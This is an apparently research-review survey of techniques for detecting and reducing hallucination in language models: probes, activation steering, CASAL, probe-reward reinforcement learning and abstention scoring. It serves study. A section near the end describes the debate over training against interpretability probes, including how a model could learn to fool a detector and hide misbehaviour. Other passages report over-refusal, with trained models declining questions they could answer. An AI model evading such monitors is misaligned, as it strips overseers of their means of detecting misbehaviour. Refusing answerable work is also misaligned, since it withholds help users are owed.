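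A probe fitted to one model generally needs retraining for another because hidden states have no common format. *Grounding Probes* avoids this by having one fixed model read other models' answers, but its threshold still works poorly for some of them. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 overall but only 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in about 10% of responses. When hallucinations are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real detections. A probe tuned on an older model may therefore become less useful as models improve, even if its AUROC doesn't change.

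Post-training can change the signal that probes detect. Cohen and colleagues found that probes on post-trained models were more accurate and transferred better than probes on base models. Ying and colleagues found the opposite for answers that gave in to a user. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected such answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 8B and Llama 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

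There is less evidence about detecting hallucination during reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking a model to reason step by step makes signs of hallucination harder to detect. One possible reason is that a model that has reached a false answer through reasoning may state it with little uncertainty. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore tracks hallucination as a state that changes during the reasoning, instead of judging each step separately. This method requires access to the reasoning and its hidden states, and the best layers to probe may again differ between models.

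## Steering activations toward refusal or truth

A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones can also be used to change what a model writes. Ferrando and colleagues steered with SAE features for unfamiliar names, and Simhi and colleagues steered against errors that models make despite knowing the answer, but both were mainly testing an explanation. Other researchers have developed steering methods to reduce hallucination. These methods reduce false answers, but partly because the models decline to answer more often, and the gains in accuracy are mostly small. The most practical version trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, and on its main tests it beats ordinary fine-tuning by at most three points.

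### Computing the vector and choosing its strength

Most steering vectors come from two contrasting sets of examples, such as questions that a model declines and questions that it answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, describe the simplest recipe, which subtracts the average hidden state of one set from that of the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

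$H^+$ contains hidden states from examples of the desired behaviour, and $H^-$ contains hidden states from the other examples. While the model generates text, the software replaces $h$ with $h'$ at a chosen layer, usually for every new token.

Suppose hidden states have only three numbers, and they average (1, 3, 0) on declined questions and (2, 1, 0) on answered ones. Then $v$ is (−1, 2, 0). With a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5, the hidden state (2, 0, 1) becomes (1.5, 1, 1). A very small $\alpha$ doesn't change the text, and a very large one makes it incoherent, as happened in Gemma.

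Steering with a constant vector has a basic limitation. Suppose the model abstains whenever $v \cdot h$ exceeds some threshold. After steering, the score is

$$v \cdot (h + \alpha v) = v \cdot h + \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

so every question's score rises by the same amount, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold. In the example, the score rises by 2.5, from −2 to 0.5. The model abstains more often, but the order in which it gives up on questions stays the same. Real models are not this simple, but a constant push toward refusal probably can't be much more selective than the signal the model already uses. Steering toward truth is more ambitious, because it tries to change the answer.

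### Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known early attempt is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to get 5,918 examples. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, they trained a linear probe to tell true examples from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on examples not used in training.

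They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $x_k$ of each one:

$$x_k' = x_k + \alpha\,\sigma_k\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the direction from the average false example to the average true one, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it. The researchers settled on $\alpha = 15$, a shift of 15 standard deviations. This is very large, so the method has the same problem as the strong edits to Gemma and Claude.

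The direction still matters. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues tuned the strength for each kind of direction and scored answers on being both truthful and informative. A random direction raised the score from 30.5% to 31.2%, the probe's own weights raised it to 34.8%, and the difference in averages raised it to 42.3%. So a direction that detects falsehoods well may not be the best one for steering a model away from them.

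The next table compares the method with alternatives that use the same 5% of the questions.

| LLaMA-7B | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Solved examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering scored higher than fine-tuning but lower than a prompt with solved examples. It produced larger gains in Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built from LLaMA-7B. Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

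Some of the improvement comes from abstention, since TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. The combined score is the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate, so dividing it by the truthful rate gives the share of informative answers. For Vicuna, this share fell from about 93% to 84%. Steering made LLaMA-7B's own answers much more truthful but did little to help it choose between answers it was given. Its multiple-choice accuracy in the table's experiment went from 25.7% to 25.9%.

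Steering also reduced fluency, which Li and colleagues measured by how well the steered models predicted ordinary web text. Vicuna's average loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so the typical probability it gave to the actual next token fell by about half. For Alpaca, that probability fell by about 30%.

The evidence that the directions learned from TruthfulQA transfer to other datasets is modest. Steering with them raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. But the model only had to rank the right answer above a false one written by GPT-4, so these figures don't measure how often it would hallucinate when answering freely.

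*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on four reasoning benchmarks with three newer models. Accuracy rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +3.5 points, so none matched the large gains on TruthfulQA.

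### CASAL puts the steering into the weights

A developer wants a model to decline some questions and answer others, so steering its activations in the same direction for every question is unsuitable. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), which trains one layer of a model to steer activations in different directions for different questions.

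They sampled ten answers to each question, calling it known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they recorded the hidden state $a(x)$ at the last token of each question $x$, in layer 16 of 32. The vector $v$ is the average for unknown questions minus the average for known ones. Each question then gets a target:

$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + \alpha v & \text{if } x \text{ is unknown} \\ a(x) - \alpha v & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \end{cases}$$

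with $\alpha = 4$. Training changes part of layer 16 so that its new output $\hat a(x)$ comes close to the target:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}} \lVert t(x) - \hat a(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}} \lVert t(x) - \hat a(x) \rVert^2$$

This loss has no term for the words of the reply, so the model learns to abstain only because the shifted hidden state causes its later layers to abstain.

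After training, the layer no longer has the labels, so the direction it pushes can depend only on the hidden state. Suppose a question with a given hidden state is unknown with probability $p$, when known and unknown questions are weighted equally. The output that minimises the loss is then $a + \alpha(2p-1)v$. At $p = 0.9$ the layer should push toward refusal by $3.2v$, and at $p = 0.5$ it should not push at all. CASAL therefore acts roughly like a probe that controls the strength of a steering vector. This removes the main defect of constant steering, but its steering can only be as selective as the information in the hidden state allows.

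Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions whose replies contain no refusal phrase. The table compares CASAL with three kinds of fine-tuning: supervised training on example replies, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. "Declined" and "right" refer to known questions. For TriviaQA, the training questions came from Wikipedia and the test questions from the wider web. For PopQA, the training and test questions came from different groups.

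| Method | TriviaQA: hallucination rate | Declined | Right | PopQA: hallucination rate | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| Supervised | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

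CASAL has the lowest hallucination rate on both sets, but its lead over supervised training is three points on TriviaQA and less than one on PopQA. Its clearest advantage is declining fewer known questions on TriviaQA. With 640 training examples, it also matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800.

The number of correct answers CASAL loses depends on what share of the questions the model can answer. The researchers labelled about 73% of the TriviaQA web questions as known, but only 26% of PopQA. Per 1,000 questions in these proportions, CASAL would prevent about 49 attempts at unknown questions on TriviaQA and lose about 42 correct answers. On PopQA, it would prevent about 375 and lose about 18. CASAL is much more selective than abstaining at random in both cases, but a developer whose users mostly ask easy questions might reasonably decide not to use it.

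All of these figures are somewhat imprecise because they rely on phrase matching. After CASAL training, one reply about the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, begins by saying that the model has no information about him, then describes a Duke of Nemours who lived from 1868 to 1926, although the prince lived from 1814 to 1896. The reply counts as an abstention rather than a hallucination because of its opening phrase. A reply can also contain both a refusal phrase and the right answer, so some of the "declined" and "right" figures add up to more than 100%.

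The most impressive result comes from training on TriviaQA and testing on EntityQA, the questions about players, films, cities and songs that Ferrando and colleagues compiled. CASAL's hallucination rate was 11.7%, compared with 23.1% for supervised training, 18.3% for DPO and 12.8% for GRPO. The model trained with CASAL declined to answer 13.8% of the questions whose answers it knew, compared with 29.8% after supervised training. But the paper gives the untrained model the same hallucination rate and accuracy on EntityQA as on TriviaQA, and that accuracy conflicts with another EntityQA figure in the paper. This looks like a copying error, so it is uncertain how much CASAL improved on the untrained model.

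CASAL seems to preserve general ability. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 68.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 77.5% to 77.0%. CASAL also reduced hallucination from 72.4% to 33.3% in a model that answers questions about pictures of food, though refusals of known questions rose from 13.9% to 25.4%. Yang and colleagues did not test long answers or reasoning models.

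In a comparison with CASAL, adding a steering vector during generation reduced hallucination by a similar amount, but it cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10% when applied at layer 30. The choice of layer 30 makes steering look worse, since both methods worked best between layers 10 and 20.

The claim that CASAL uses 30 times less computation than LoRA is correct only for the last stage of training. At that stage, CASAL updates about 1% of the model's weights and doesn't have to run the other layers. By the paper's count, full fine-tuning uses about three times as much computation as LoRA, so LoRA uses roughly 30 times as much as CASAL. But the model must first process each question up to layer 16 to produce the hidden states. If both methods go through the data three times, including this step reduces the saving to about fivefold by the paper's formulas. Every method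 in the comparison also needs the ten sampled answers per question, which may well take more computation than the training.

### Steering toward confidence

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, called USteer, needs no labelled examples of truth or refusal. It uses the logit lens to find the leading token $c$ at an intermediate layer, then moves the hidden state $x$ in the direction that makes the model more confident in that token:

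$$g(z) = \frac{(w_c \cdot z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha \frac{\nabla_x g}{\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert}$$

Here $z$ is $x$ after the rescaling that the model normally applies before choosing a token, and $w_c$ holds the output weights for $c$. The gradient $\nabla_x g$ points in the direction that raises the confidence score $g$ fastest. The method recalculates it for each token and each steered layer, which adds about 2% to 6% to the time per token.

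USteer strengthens the prediction already present at an intermediate layer, which is almost the opposite of DoLa, which subtracts an earlier layer's prediction. If the model would have output the token predicted at that intermediate layer anyway, steering mostly raises that token's probability. Steering can correct an error when later layers would have replaced a good candidate, or when changing a token early in the reasoning leads to a different conclusion.

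The table shows accuracy before and after steering. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge and AQuA tests algebra, both with multiple-choice questions. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9% → 54.1% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 34.2% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 77.7% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 70.7% | 79.9% → 81.0% | 54.7% → 55.1% |
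| Qwen-2.5-14B | 84.4% → 85.3% | 72.5% → 75.6% | 91.5% → 91.7% | 75.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 86.5% → 86.9% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 94.5% → 95.0% | 77.2% → 77.2% |

All four tests require a definite answer, so a model can't gain accuracy just by hedging less. The improvements are therefore corrected errors, but the largest model got only 12 more questions right out of 3,023. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are too wide for firm conclusions when the model always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, Llama-3.2-1B's gains of two to three points on CommonsenseQA held up over repeated runs, though every run used the same questions.

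It is also unclear why the method works. It assumes that answers with higher confidence scores are more likely to be right. But for Llama-3.2-1B on StrategyQA, the score from the last three layers predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Steering brought its largest gain in this same test, 11 questions out of 229, so either the gain was partly luck or something other than the score's accuracy explains it.

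USteer helps most when the model is unsure. For Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose by 2.6 points overall but by 6.7 points on the least confident quarter of answers, which leaves a gain of about 1.2 points on the rest. Liu and colleagues warn that steering may reinforce errors the model is already confident about, such as those Huang and colleagues found common after post-training.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Semantic entropy detects likely errors by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning, and at the highest sampling temperature, USteer reduced the average number of different answers in five attempts from 2.37 to 2.20. Zhao and colleagues used steering to lower a model's stated confidence because it was too high. USteer instead raises internal confidence whether or not the answer is right, so calibration could easily get worse even as accuracy improves. Liu and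 colleagues don't report calibration.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering is only worth the trouble if it does something that a sentence in the prompt can't. Wu and colleagues tested this with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. A grader model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

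$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three is zero, $S$ is zero, so a method that steers strongly but ruins the text scores zero. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with SAE features did worse than steering with a difference in averages. Only one steering method, which the researchers designed themselves, was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning.

Part of the problem with SAEs was the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervised examples to select and label features and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This substantially corrects the original result, but prompting had outperformed fine-tuning in that comparison, so matching LoRA would not be enough to beat prompting.

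A model can more easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge than one to tell the truth, because an instruction to be accurate doesn't give it any missing facts. Llama switched from the polar bear to the Arctic fox under such an instruction. The comparison by Li and colleagues is closer to the problem, and there too the prompt with solved examples scored six points higher than steering. Adding steering to that prompt gained another 1.9 points.

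An obvious alternative to CASAL for abstention is to instruct the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison with such an instruction. Huang and colleagues tried one, and it had a large effect on only one of four models. Training may therefore be more dependable than a prompt, but establishing that would require testing CASAL, the instruction and supervised fine-tuning on the same model and questions.

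## Reinforcement learning with probe scores as the reward

CASAL trains one layer of a model to imitate a steered hidden state. Another way to use a model's internals in training is to score the text it writes with a probe, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring text more likely. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google. Their paper, *Features as Rewards* (2026), reports a 58% reduction in hallucination.

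Training alone achieves much less than the 58% reduction in false claims, which also depends on a monitor that interrupts the model as it writes. Without the monitor, the trained model makes 10% fewer false claims than it did before training. The monitor reduces false claims by 31% even without training.

### Four probes and a fact-checker

Prasad and colleagues first had Gemma write roughly 84,000 long answers to prompts from LongFact++, the dataset that Obeso and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then picked out checkable claims and checked each one twice using web search. Some answers were lost to technical errors during checking, leaving about 77,000 answers with about 5 million claims in total. Gemini classified 65% of these claims as supported and 23% as unsupported. For the other 12%, it had too little information or its two verdicts disagreed.

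The researchers then told Gemma that a grader had flagged one of the unsupported claims, and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemini judged that only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error without introducing a new one. Retractions are easier, because the model only has to identify the doubtful claim and withdraw it, and 69% of them succeeded.

The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states. The localization probe finds where each claim starts and ends, and the classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is hallucinated. The correction and retraction probes estimate whether Gemma's response to a flag has succeeded. All four are small neural networks, so they are more flexible than a linear probe.

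At each training step, Gemma answers a batch of prompts, and the researchers flag claims that the classification probe scores at 0.7 or higher. In a separate conversation, Gemma writes 32 responses to each flag. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes these responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them using the copy's hidden states. Training makes responses that score above the average for their claim more likely. The main run had 360 steps of about 33,000 responses each.

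The rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \operatorname{clip}(p), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\operatorname{clip}(p - \lambda)$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate that the response succeeded, and clip keeps its input between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes at every step:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the current share of retractions. If Gemma retracts more than 40% of the time, $\lambda$ rises and the reward for retractions falls. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.46, while a correction with a score of 0.7 gets 0.7. The frozen copy also generates a written assessment of each response. Illegible responses get a reward of −0.2 and vague ones get 0, regardless of the probe score.

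Without some penalty, the model would probably have learned to retract nearly everything. After 60 steps, it was successfully retracting 50% of the false claims the monitor caught and correcting under 3%. By the end, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The combined success rate was no higher than at step 60, so the later steps mostly replaced retractions with corrections.

The reward applies only to Gemma's responses to flags, so any improvement in its original answers is a side effect.

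### Taking the 58% apart

For the test, Gemma answered 999 new prompts while the monitor, made up of the localization and classification probes, flagged likely hallucinations. The researchers inserted Gemma's response to each flag into its answer and let it continue from there. In one example, Gemma gave the names and jobs of the YouTuber PewDiePie's parents, then added that it didn't know anything about their names. In the best-performing version, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flag, and the researchers kept the action used in most of them and the response with the highest probe score.

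The table gives averages per answer over three runs, calculated from the paper's full results. The third column is the number of false claims fixed or retracted minus the number of true claims that Gemma wrongly corrected or retracted.

| Setup | False claims written | Net claims resolved | False claims left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 17.5 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | – | 15.8 | 10% |
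| Untrained model, responses inserted | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, responses not inserted | 15.8 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 9.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 responses inserted | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

Of the 58 points, ten come from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 come from Gemma making fewer false claims in the rest of the answer after responses have been inserted into the text. The last 13 come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

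The 35 points are the hardest to interpret. According to Goodfire's web summary, also titled *Features as Rewards*, inserting responses gives a 24.9% reduction even with the untrained model. Yet only about a fifth of the untrained model's responses to correctly flagged claims succeed. Interruptions seem to make Gemma more careful, even if they are mostly wrong. A useful control would be to insert a stock sentence such as "I should double-check that", or to interrupt at random places, but the researchers don't report either.

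A fairer measure of the training compares the trained and untrained models under the same monitor, with responses inserted. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 25 points (from 31% to 57%). About ten of these points come from the model's own answers, nine from a larger effect of the inserted text, and six from better responses. Choosing the best of 32 responses adds only one or two points.

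A "resolved" false claim still appears in the answer, because Gemma adds its response after the claim instead of replacing it. In the best version, Gemma fixes 22% of the false claims that the monitor catches, properly retracts 36%, and handles the remaining 42% badly. The monitor catches only 56% of false claims, so Gemma successfully corrects about one of the roughly ten false claims in each answer.

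### The monitor's errors

The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data when Gemini supplied the claim boundaries. In the full system, where the localization probe found the claims, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.56 at a threshold of 0.7. So the system missed 44% of hallucinated claims, and 15% of the claims it flagged weren't hallucinated.

Before training, when responses were inserted, Gemma maintained about 38% of the claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained almost none, because training rewarded corrections and retractions but never rewarded maintaining a claim. Gemma learned to treat a flag as proof of an error, so the monitor's flags determine which claims it corrects or retracts. At this threshold, Gemma wrongly corrects or retracts about one claim per answer.

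Some of the failures are strange. In one answer about taxation, Gemma invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, then retracted both the details and the case itself, which is a well-known US Supreme Court decision. In another, Gemma wrote partway through discussing a real case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, that it had never heard of the case. It then continued to discuss the case and retract what it had written. The researchers found this kind of failure in about 3% of answers with inserted responses.

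### Fewer claims, or better ones?

Making fewer claims explains little of the result. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer by itself, compared with 63.6 for the untrained model. Inserting responses lowered this to 59.1, a fall of 7%, while the number of false claims written fell by 45%. The number of claims that Gemini didn't label as false rose from about 46 to about 50 per answer.

The hallucination rate per claim fell from 28% to 25% for the model alone, and to about 12% for the best version of the whole system. These rates exclude claims that Gemini had too little information to check, whereas Obeso and colleagues counted such claims as hallucinated. Training could therefore have lowered the rate by teaching Gemma to make claims that are harder to check, without making its answers more truthful. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether the share of uncheckable claims changed.

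Training had little effect on most other tests. When Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers, it preferred the trained model's in 508. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, the largest change on any of ten benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is probably not chance, although the paper describes performance as similar across all the benchmarks. The benchmark setup may also hide other declines. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on a mathematics test where Google reports 83.8%, which suggests that the setup misread many answers.

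### One model as teacher and examiner

Gemini labelled the claims used to train the probes and graded the final answers, with the same prompts and tools. The probes, trained to predict Gemini's labels, supplied the reward for training Gemma. If Gemini's grading is too lenient on some kind of correction, training will tend to produce more corrections of that kind, and the final test will count them as successes.

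In one published example, Gemma cited a 2010 study by "Weinberg et al.", then wrote that no such study existed and that the finding came from "numerous studies". Gemini marked this as fixed, and did the same when Gemma replaced an invented motorway accident with a general statement about the causes of blood loss. Both responses are improvements, but they are closer to retracting a claim than to recovering a fact.

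Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand during the project, but they don't say how often their judgments matched Gemini's. Having people or an unrelated model grade the final answers would be a fairly easy way to find out how much of the 58% depends on how Gemini grades.

### Fine-tuning on the same labels

Ordinary fine-tuning on Gemini's labels is a simpler way to teach a model to correct itself than reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested whether it works as well. An early attempt used only the correction data and raised the rate of successful corrections by just 2% to 4%. After requests from outside readers, they ran a later one with both corrections and retractions. With responses inserted, the fine-tuned model reduced hallucination by 39.4%, eight points more than the untrained model with the same monitor. Without insertion, the reduction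 was 9.6%, compared with 31% for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's own answers did not improve.

This favours reinforcement learning, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers evaluated one fine-tuning run, which processed about 350,000 examples including repeats, while the reinforcement learning runs each processed nearly 12 million responses. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the larger amount of training. That is also an argument for the probes, since they make training on so many responses practical.

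The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's own written ratings, from 1 to 10. They took up to 256 responses to each flag from the untrained model and selected one using either the probes or the ratings. With 256 responses, the probes' choices succeeded 34% of the time and Gemma's 22%, compared with 17% for a single response. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it hallucinate more.

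Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma's hidden states contain a better ranking than Gemma can express in writing. That may be right, but they trained the probes on hundreds of thousands of labelled responses and gave Gemma no such training for its written ratings. A better test would be to fine-tune Gemma on the same labels to write ratings. The researchers also didn't compare their method with ordinary abstention training or with giving Gemma a search engine.

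### The cost of the reward

The paper estimates that using Gemini with web search to score the responses would have cost at least $344,064 over the first 300 steps:

$$32{,}768 \times 300 \times \frac{\$35}{1{,}000} = \$344{,}064$$

This counts only the search fee, at one search per response. Computing the probe-based rewards for the same steps cost $3,818, using 128 graphics processors for 12.43 hours at $2.40 an hour each. The ratio of the search fee to the probe cost is about 90 to 1. Goodfire's web summary puts the whole training run at roughly $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for the rewards alone.

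But the $3,818 leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, and then graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price and one search per request, this would cost about $58,000, which reduces the saving to roughly sixfold. The saving would grow if developers reused the labels in later runs, at least until the model changed enough to need new ones.

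### The dispute over training against probes

Many people concerned with AI safety object to using interpretability in training at all. They mostly worry about deceptive models, not hallucination. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz in 2025 called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique", because it ruins the tool developers need to notice misbehaviour. Byrnes agrees with both about straightforward versions of this training.

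For hallucination, the prediction is that a model will learn to get high probe scores without becoming more truthful. It might change its hidden states so that the probe scores false claims as true, or find wording that the probe scores too highly.

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist and a co-author of the study, concedes that naive training against a probe teaches the model to evade detection. He replies that the study addresses this by running the reward probes on the hidden states of the frozen copy. The model in training can therefore raise its score only by changing the text it writes, not by rearranging its own hidden states.

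This deals well with the worry about hidden states but not the one about wording. Byrnes points out that if a model happens to behave badly in a way the probe doesn't detect, the reward will still make that behaviour more common. Training could make convincing but false corrections more common in this way.

There is some evidence that Gemma mostly didn't learn to fool the probes. During training, the share of correctly flagged claims that Gemini graded as successfully handled rose from 17% to 52% with a single response. Gemma could have fooled Gemini too, since the probes learned from Gemini, but Gemini, unlike the probes, could search the web.

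Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. When they used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses, the success rate was about 55% whether the probes read the frozen copy's hidden states or the trained model's. The monitor caught 62% of the untrained model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. These results are reassuring, but the test was not very severe, because using the frozen copy had removed the direct incentive to change the hidden states.

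Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He notes that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he doesn't see why internals should be uniquely off limits. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, since the model may eventually develop hidden states that no probe can read. He also says that nobody knows how much harder a probe is to break when the model gets only the probe's score. *Features as Rewards* provides some encouraging evidence on this, from one model and a fairly short training run.

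Critics replying to Nanda say that developers need a detector they have never trained against. Otherwise, when they stop detecting bad behaviour, they can't tell whether it has stopped or become hidden. McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing, which he describes as hypothetical so far. The problem is much less serious for hallucination than for deception, because anyone can look up whether a claim is true. But the fact-checker must be independent of the one used to train the probes, and in this study it wasn't.

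As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication. The nearest later result is negative and comes from robotics. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) identified SAE features in a robot's control model that were associated with success in a small pilot. It was easy to select actions that scored much higher on these features, but the robot didn't succeed more often. The experiment involved no language model and no retraining, so it is weak evidence about Gemma, but it does show that an internal signal can be associated with success without being a useful reward.

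## Abstention training and calibration rewards

Developers can also train a model to abstain without examining its internals. They score its answers, choosing how many points to give for a right answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". Reinforcement learning with a suitable scoring rule removes many more false answers than abstaining at random would. Supervised training on examples of "I don't know" is less dependable and in one comparison did no better than random abstention.

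### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors statistically expected, because producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They imagine a test that mixes true statements with random false ones in equal numbers. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

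$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false replies to a question, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities for text are. A question about a birthday has 364 false replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the birthday statements in the test, at least 19% of the birthday statements it writes should be false.

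Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. But a model with a large $\delta$ can avoid errors that the bound would otherwise require. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* had already proved a narrower version of the bound that did not cover prompts or abstentions.

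Kalai and colleagues blame tests for the hallucinations that survive post-training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an abstention below a decent answer that contains hallucinations. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

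### Scoring with a confidence target

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only above the target. The table applies the rule to the two models from the 1,000-question example. Model A got 600 right and 400 wrong, and Model B got 500 right and 150 wrong and abstained on the other 350.

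| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 350 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −600 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3,000 | −850 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. Model A scores higher under ordinary grading, and Model B overtakes it once the target passes about 0.29. At 0.9, both do worse than a model that never answers, because neither has adjusted to the target. Kalai and colleagues want models to adjust, which they call behavioural calibration. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the scoring rule, since a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

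This is an argument from incentives, and the paper doesn't include a training experiment. Other researchers have since trained models with different scoring rules, and their results mostly support the argument.

### Teaching refusals by example

The simplest form of abstention training sorts questions by whether the model can answer them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if all were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on the whole set, a method known as R-Tuning.

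Models trained this way also refuse questions they could have answered, which is a known fault of the approach. After R-Tuning on factual questions, one model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got only 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. In the comparison with CASAL, supervised training nearly doubled how often the model declined TriviaQA questions it knew the answers to.

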